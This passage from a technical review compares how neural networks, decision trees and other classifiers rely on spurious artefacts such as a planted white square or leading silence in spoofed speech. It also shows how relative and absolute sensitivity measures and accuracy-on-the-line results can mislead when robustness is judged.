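All three models classified the test images almost perfectly when the images contained the square, but their accuracy fell sharply without it. The vision transformer lost the most accuracy and the convolutional network the least on all four datasets. Longer training made the networks rely on the square more.

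Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) followed this up by testing vision transformers with and without positional encodings, the numbers that encode each tile's position in the image. According to their results and conclusion, transformers with positional encodings relied on the square most, and those without them came much closer to the convolutional networks. In their abstract, however, they report the reverse, that transformers without positional encodings were especially likely to ignore the real image.

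The version in the results makes more sense for this artefact. Suppose the white square fills exactly one tile. Without positional encodings, the transformer receives a white tile but no direct information about its position, which it can only infer from the part of the image that is missing. A small change in how the network represents its input can therefore make an artefact easy or hard to use, even if its depth barely changes.

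The ranking of the three designs may also depend on the artefact. A multilayer perceptron has separate weights for every pixel, so it can easily learn a rule about position, whereas a convolutional network's filters respond to the square the same way wherever it is. If the square's colour had indicated the class instead, convolution would not have had this advantage. Suhail and colleagues also planted brightness cues, but their published comparison of the designs covers only position.

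The studies measure reliance as the difference in accuracy with and without the artefact, but this difference also depends on how well a network can learn the real task. Suppose network A falls from 100% to 50% when the square disappears and network B falls from 100% to 75%. By this measure, A relies on the square more. But if A would have reached only 55% after training on clean images and B would have reached 90%, training with the square lowered A's accuracy on clean images by 5 points and B's by 15. Neither study describes a control trained on clean images, which matters because vision transformers often learn poorly from small datasets.

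Both studies also found that higher learning rates made networks rely more on the artefact, but *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. A difference between two designs compared at a single learning rate may therefore be an effect of that rate.

### Decision trees and networks

Few experiments have given shallow and deep classifiers the same planted artefact. Experiments on shallow classifiers alone show that these can fail just as badly as networks. *Causal bootstrapping* (2019) changed the brightness of handwritten digits according to their label and trained a random forest on them. The forest did well on a test set where brightness matched the digit but fell almost to chance on one where it did not. A forest trained on data resampled to break this link did well on both test sets.

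Shallow classifiers also differ in how much they rely on artefacts. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) used artificial data in which the classes formed concentric circles, with added artefacts that made the classes easier to separate. A support vector machine that could draw curved boundaries was more robust to the artefacts than logistic regression, which could draw only straight boundaries and so could not learn the real difference between the classes.

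*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared neural networks with gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Agents learned to fetch a ball of a given colour in a small grid world, with a red box beside the right ball, beside a wrong one, or absent. The agents that used trees outperformed those that used neural networks in all three cases. An analysis of individual features suggested that the networks relied more on misleading cues. But the trees also did better without the box, so part of their advantage may have come from being better at the task.

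Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They trained models to predict how likely one optimisation algorithm, which searches for the lowest value of a mathematical function, was to beat another. The artefact came from the data rather than being planted by the experimenters, but all the models received the same features and faced the same intervention.

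Both algorithms use only the order of a function's values. If the values at three points are 1, 2 and 3, changing them to 1, 20 and 21 does not change the search. Tanaka and colleagues stretched and compressed the test functions' values without changing their order, then reran both algorithms and confirmed that the correct predictions had not changed. Experimenters who add noise to speech can rarely be as sure that the real evidence is intact.

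The models received 59 numerical features of each function. The stretching changed 23 of them and left the other 36 unchanged. The training set contained 100 versions of each of 24 functions, and the test set contained ten new versions of each. A model could therefore do well by recognising a function from the spacing of its values, even though this spacing does not affect either algorithm.

The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average.

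| Model | All features, original test data | All features, stretched test data | Unchanging features only, either test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

All three models lost most of their accuracy on the stretched functions and did worse there than models of the same type trained without the changing features. The network's R² fell by 0.62 and each tree model's by 0.66, a difference too small to rank them. When Tanaka and colleagues repeated the stretching with four other random draws, the network's R² was between −0.04 and 0.13.

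Adding rank-based features to the original ones did not help. The experimenters computed a second version of every feature from the ranks of the values, which stretching cannot change, and gave the models both versions. R² on stretched functions was still only 0.25 for the network, 0.16 for the random forest and 0.18 for the boosted trees. When the models had only the rank-based features, R² was 0.66, 0.62 and 0.61, respectively.

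Augmentation helped all three models by similar amounts. Tanaka and colleagues added one stretched copy of each training function, then tested the models that had both versions of the features on functions stretched in new ways. The network's R² rose from 0.26 to 0.69, the random forest's from 0.24 to 0.63 and the boosted trees' from 0.26 to 0.62. Every model had augmentation here, whereas only the network had it in the spoofing experiments.

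The task was to predict a number rather than a class. Because the network received hand-designed features instead of raw data, the experiment could not test whether learning features from raw data increases reliance on artefacts. It also covered only 24 functions. When the network was trained without any data from a given function, its predictions for that function were worse than always guessing the average, with or without augmentation.

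## What a difference in sensitivity says about robustness

A robust detector keeps its errors low when the data change in ways its developers did not plan for, but an intervention tests only one change. A detector that hardly reacts to added silence may therefore still fail on fakes from a new speech generator, and one that reacts strongly may detect them well. How well sensitivity predicts robustness depends on why the detector is or isn't sensitive.

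### Causes of low and high sensitivity

Low sensitivity can have four causes:

- The classifier ignores the cue, as AASIST did once both classes in its training data contained the watermark.
- The features cannot carry the cue. Cepstral coefficients, for example, preserved almost none of the inaudible sound in the music recordings.
- The classifier was already too inaccurate to lose much, like the frame-level network that Chettri and colleagues trained on untrimmed recordings.
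- The intervention missed the cue. Cutting keypad tones from spoofed recordings left them starting with speech, which also marked them as spoofed.

A classifier is safe from the artefact only if it ignores the cue or never receives it. A network that ignores silence today may learn to use it if retrained on data in which only one class contains silence, but a back end can't learn a cue that its front end removes.

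A poor baseline can make a large effect look small. If an artefact makes two detectors each accept half of the fakes they used to reject, one that accepted 5% of fakes now accepts 52.5%, and one that accepted 60% now accepts 80%. The increases are 47.5 and 20 percentage points, although the artefact reversed the same share of correct rejections in both.

High sensitivity can mean that the classifier uses an artefact or that the intervention removed real evidence. Either can make a detector useless in practice. Better training data can address the first problem, for example by breaking a link between silence and the label, but it cannot restore speech that a filter has removed.

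### One pretrained encoder and five training recipes

Rubio and colleagues measured sensitivity in five detectors with the same design, a pretrained speech encoder followed by a graph network. Two were trained on ASVspoof 2019 with RawBoost augmentation, one with a frozen encoder and one with a fine-tuned encoder. A third, also fine-tuned, used a broader augmentation recipe that randomly trimmed non-speech, added echo and background noise, and simulated telephone codecs. The last two used the same recipes as the two fine-tuned detectors, with extra training data from ASVspoof 5, a newer dataset in the same series.

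The measure is a detection cost, which weights the two kinds of error by how often they can occur and how much harm they do. Suppose 5% of recordings are spoofed, and accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. The average cost per recording is then

0.95 × 1 × (false rejection rate) + 0.05 × 10 × (false acceptance rate)

Accepting everything costs 0.5 and rejecting everything costs 0.95. Dividing by the cheaper of these gives the normalised cost:

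1.9 × (false rejection rate) + (false acceptance rate)

With these weights, a cost of 0.26 could mean that a detector accepts 26% of fakes and rejects no genuine recordings. A detector with a cost of 1 is no more useful than one that accepts everything.

The table shows the effect of adding four seconds of silence to the start of spoofed recordings from the 2019 evaluation set. The experimenters published the cost before the change and its relative increase, which determine the other two columns. For example, the fine-tuned model's cost after the change is 0.004 × (1 + 63.73) = 0.26.

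| Model | Cost before | Relative increase | Cost after | Absolute increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 0.109 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.004 | 63.73 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned with trimming | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, more data | 0.006 | 15.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned with trimming, more data | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Rounding matters for the smallest baselines. A published cost of 0.004 could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, so the fine-tuned model's cost after the change lies between 0.23 and 0.29. That range includes the 0.26 for the frozen model but not the 0.30 for the model trained with trimming on the 2019 data.

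The fine-tuned model is about 45 times as sensitive as the frozen one by the relative measure but about 1.6 times as sensitive by the absolute measure, and the two have the same cost after the attack. The model trained with trimming has a small relative increase mainly because its cost was already much higher before the attack, and its cost after the attack is the highest of all five models.

Rubio and colleagues conclude that more training data does not stop a model from using the shortcut if the new data have the same artefact. They base this on a test that put noise instead of silence at the start of fakes, where the relative increase for the fine-tuned model with more data was 18.83. The result for silence supports this too, since the model's cost still rose about sixteenfold. But this model also had the lowest cost under attack, so someone who expected forgers to add silence would choose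 it over the other four.

### Whether the models used silence

Four seconds of silence at the start can push nearly all the speech out of the detector's input, so the missing speech might explain the drop in performance. Silence at the end is a better test, because a detector that keeps the first four seconds still receives the speech. The fine-tuned model's cost rose to about 0.18 even with the silence at the end, so missing speech probably does not explain the whole effect.

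The direction of the change also suggests a shortcut. When the experimenters added silence to the start of both genuine and spoofed recordings, the fine-tuned model's relative increase was 63.07, compared with 63.73 when they added it only to spoofed ones. The added silence therefore slightly reduced errors on genuine recordings while making many fakes pass. A detector would behave this way if it had learned that genuine recordings contain more silence.

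Rubio and colleagues describe the models trained with trimming as fully decoupled from this shortcut. Their results support this fairly well for the model trained only on 2019 data, whose cost fell by about a tenth when both classes received silence at the start, but not for the model trained on more data. That model's cost fell when only the fakes received silence, but rose from 0.26 to 0.52 when both classes did, and to 0.91 when both received noise instead. Added silence or noise apparently makes this model more likely to label a recording as fake, which altering only the fakes would not have revealed.

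The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of trimming, because the broader recipe changed several other things, including how the detector pads short recordings.

Extra training data also changed which interventions did the most damage, making the fine-tuned model less sensitive to silence but much more sensitive to noise. With loud noise throughout both classes, the model's cost rose to 0.30, compared with only 0.02 without the extra data. Rubio and colleagues point out that the ASVspoof 5 training data increased the differences in loudness between the classes.

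### A low-frequency cut and telephone codecs

Removing everything below 2 kHz from both classes harmed all five models. The relative and absolute measures rank them in almost opposite orders.

| Model | Relative increase | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 15.96 | 1.85 |
| Fine-tuned | 32.99 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned with trimming | 8.03 | 1.83 |
| Fine-tuned, more data | 71.43 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned with trimming, more data | 3.78 | 1.25 |

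Rubio and colleagues attribute this damage to the loss of real evidence. That is plausible, but the cost is not enough to confirm it. When they filtered only the fakes, the cost fell for the frozen model and both models trained with trimming, so filtering pushed these models towards classifying recordings as spoofed. With the weights in the example above, a cost of 1.85 would mean that a detector rejected nearly every genuine recording.

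Such a shift in scores raises the cost at a fixed threshold even if the classes remain perfectly separated. The EER on filtered recordings would show whether the models separate the classes less well or only need a new threshold.

Telephone codecs affected the models more evenly. On ASVspoof 2021, which contains fakes sent through telephone and internet connections, the mobile codec GSM raised the cost by 81% for the fine-tuned model and 68% for the one trained with trimming on the same 2019 data. Another codec, G.722, had almost no effect on any model. Rubio and colleagues interpret similar losses across models as a sign of domain shift rather than a shortcut.

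Similar losses are weaker evidence than this suggests, because all five models learned from the 2019 dataset, and a codec that destroyed an artefact they had all learned to use would also harm them all. The losses also varied somewhat, and the largest relative increase for GSM was 406%.

The relative measure also exaggerates a difference between datasets. Silence at the start of fakes raised the fine-tuned model's cost by 63.73 times its baseline on the 2019 data, but by only 0.57 times its baseline on the 2021 data. Rubio and colleagues link this fall to the way the makers of the 2021 dataset removed silence around genuine speech. But the baseline was 0.004 on the 2019 data and 0.302 on the 2021 data, so the absolute increase fell only from about 0.25 to 0.17.

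### Accuracy on new data

Resistance to silence did not guarantee better results on the 2021 dataset. Before any intervention, the fine-tuned model had a cost of 0.302 there, compared with 0.442 for the model trained with trimming on the same data and 0.736 for the frozen model. Rubio and colleagues report that the models trained with trimming lost less accuracy between datasets, but acknowledge that trimming made overall performance considerably worse.

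Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models, each on one dataset, and compared each model's accuracy on test images from the same source with its accuracy on images from another. The models included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, kernel machines and random forests as well as deep networks.

Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were tested on both the original test set and a newer one, CIFAR-10.2. When the two accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the matching point on a bell curve, the models lay almost exactly on one straight line. Across 1,060 models, accuracy on the original test set explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the newer one. The classical models lay on the same line as the deep ones, so they were no more robust than their accuracy on the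 original test set predicted.

Miller and colleagues derive such a line for a simple case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. If the shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread by γ, a linear classifier's accuracies approximately satisfy

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a point on the bell curve. Take α = 0.7 and γ = 1. A classifier with 99% accuracy falls to 94.8%, and one with 80% falls to 72.2%. The first classifier's error rate grows about fivefold and the second's by only 39%, yet the first loses 4.2 points and the second 7.8. The relative measure favours the weaker classifier and the absolute measure the stronger one, although the same shift affects both and they lie on the same line. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend looking for models that lie above the line, which do better on new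 data than their ordinary accuracy predicts.

The result doesn't apply to every change in the data, because the theorem assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. An inverted artefact breaks this assumption, since the data shift along the feature that the classifier learned to use in training. CIFAR-10.2 is also a weak test for artefacts, because its makers closely followed the original collection process and may have reproduced the same ones. However, the line was nearly as precise on CINIC-10, which takes its images from a different source.

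Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data did not follow a precise linear relationship. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital, and the hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. The models included neural networks and simpler random-feature models. In both groups, accuracy at the training hospitals could not reliably identify the models that did well at the new one.

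### Tables of data

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared boosted decision trees with neural networks on tabular data. Its 15 tasks included predicting hospital readmission, loan repayment and voting, and each tested the models on a group absent from training, such as another region. Across 19 methods and all the tasks, accuracy on familiar groups and accuracy on new groups had a correlation of 0.81. This figure pools easy and hard tasks, so it does not measure how well accuracy on the familiar group predicts which model does best on the new group within one task.

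No network or specialised robustness method consistently beat the boosted trees. The robustness methods tended to have smaller gaps between the two groups, but only because they did worse on the familiar one. The model trained with trimming in the speech experiments shows the same problem: its relative increase was small, but its cost was high.

The gap depended heavily on the task. For the best boosted trees, it ranged from 1.25 percentage points when predicting income in new regions to 34.49 when predicting students' answers at new schools. Gaps were usually larger where the proportions of the two labels had changed more, and the methods designed to handle such changes did not remove the gaps.

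Newer models follow a similar pattern. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine large pretrained networks on three of the TableShift tasks. The networks that ranked cases better in familiar groups also tended to do so in new groups, where the area under the curve typically fell by 0.003 to 0.060. Loza and colleagues found no inherent advantage in robustness, but they did not test boosted trees.

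A simpler model can cope better with some changes. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a model that adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. They compared it with LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, on 40 datasets after removing a connected region of the training data from each. The smooth model lost significantly less accuracy in the missing region (p = 0.006). But the relationship between features and outcome stayed the same there, so the experiment tested extrapolation, not reliance on an artefact.

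### When better accuracy predicts worse results

A linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new data may only mean that the new data do not test reliance on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a dataset suitable for testing reliance on misleading correlations should not produce a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies, but most of the popular benchmarks they examined do. If they are right, the match between classical and deep models on CIFAR-10 provides little evidence about which kind depends more on artefacts.

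An average can also hide the failure. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the hospital that supplied the training data, and both are then used at a new hospital.

| Patients at the new hospital | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of patients | 68% | 72% |
| The other quarter | 96% | 60% |
| All patients | 75% | 69% |

Model A is better on average but worse for three patients in four. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in chest X-rays. Across many deep networks, accuracy on the original data correlated with accuracy on the new data at 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the roughly 71,000 new images, the correlation was −0.60, so networks that were more accurate on the original data tended to be less accurate on this subset.

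The researchers searched for images that would make the correlation negative. Such a search can produce a pattern by chance, so they selected the images with one set of networks and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the hardest images had a correlation near zero. In PACS, another image dataset, only small subsets had a negative correlation, so the size of the problem varies between datasets.

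Linear classifiers can fail this way too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data negative. They also prove a lower limit on a linear classifier's error on new data under these conditions. Teney, Oh and colleagues report negative correlations in several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), and warn that choosing models by ordinary accuracy will then miss those that do best on new data.

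### Choosing between a shallow and a deep detector

A sensitivity profile, meaning a detector's responses to a range of interventions, is most useful when the user knows which changes to expect. Suppose a bank must choose between CNN1 and the SVM of Chettri and colleagues, and a share q of the fakes it receives begin with a click. At the thresholds set on unaltered recordings, the false acceptance rates in per cent are

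CNN1: 10.7 + 40.9q

SVM: 15.6 + 16.3q

The SVM and CNN1 accept the same share of fakes at q = 0.2, when a fifth of fakes begin with a click. Above that, the SVM accepts fewer. But CNN1 rejects fewer genuine customers, so if the bank weights both error rates equally, the SVM is the better choice only when more than about 40% of fakes begin with a click.

The profile gives the 40.9 and the 16.3 but not q, which depends on what forgers do, and the baseline error rates of 10.7% and 15.6% may not hold for the bank's own calls. The bank can also change the detectors before choosing. After Chettri and colleagues retrained both on trimmed speech, CNN1's EER under the click attack was 18.0% and the SVM's was 19.3%. The SVM's lower sensitivity was therefore a reason to prefer it only while the bank used the original detectors.

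Measuring the baseline errors requires recordings that other people have collected, with speakers, devices and speech generators absent from both detectors' training data. The bank should set both thresholds beforehand and report errors separately for each generator and connection type, since an average could hide a failure like the one in the X-rays.

The paper should also check whether the new recordings share the old artefacts. Rubio and colleagues found that silence differed between the classes in the ASVspoof 5 training data, as it did in the 2019 data, whereas the silence in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data had been trimmed. A detector that relied on silence could therefore do well on recordings like the training data and fail on recordings like the evaluation data.

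If the bank has no labels for its own calls, it could measure how often two detectors agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, for neural networks, agreement on new data follows a straight line when accuracy does, so one can estimate accuracy without labels. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that misleading correlations raise agreement above what accuracy would justify. Two detectors that both treat silence as a sign of genuine speech will accept the same fakes and look reliable because they agree.
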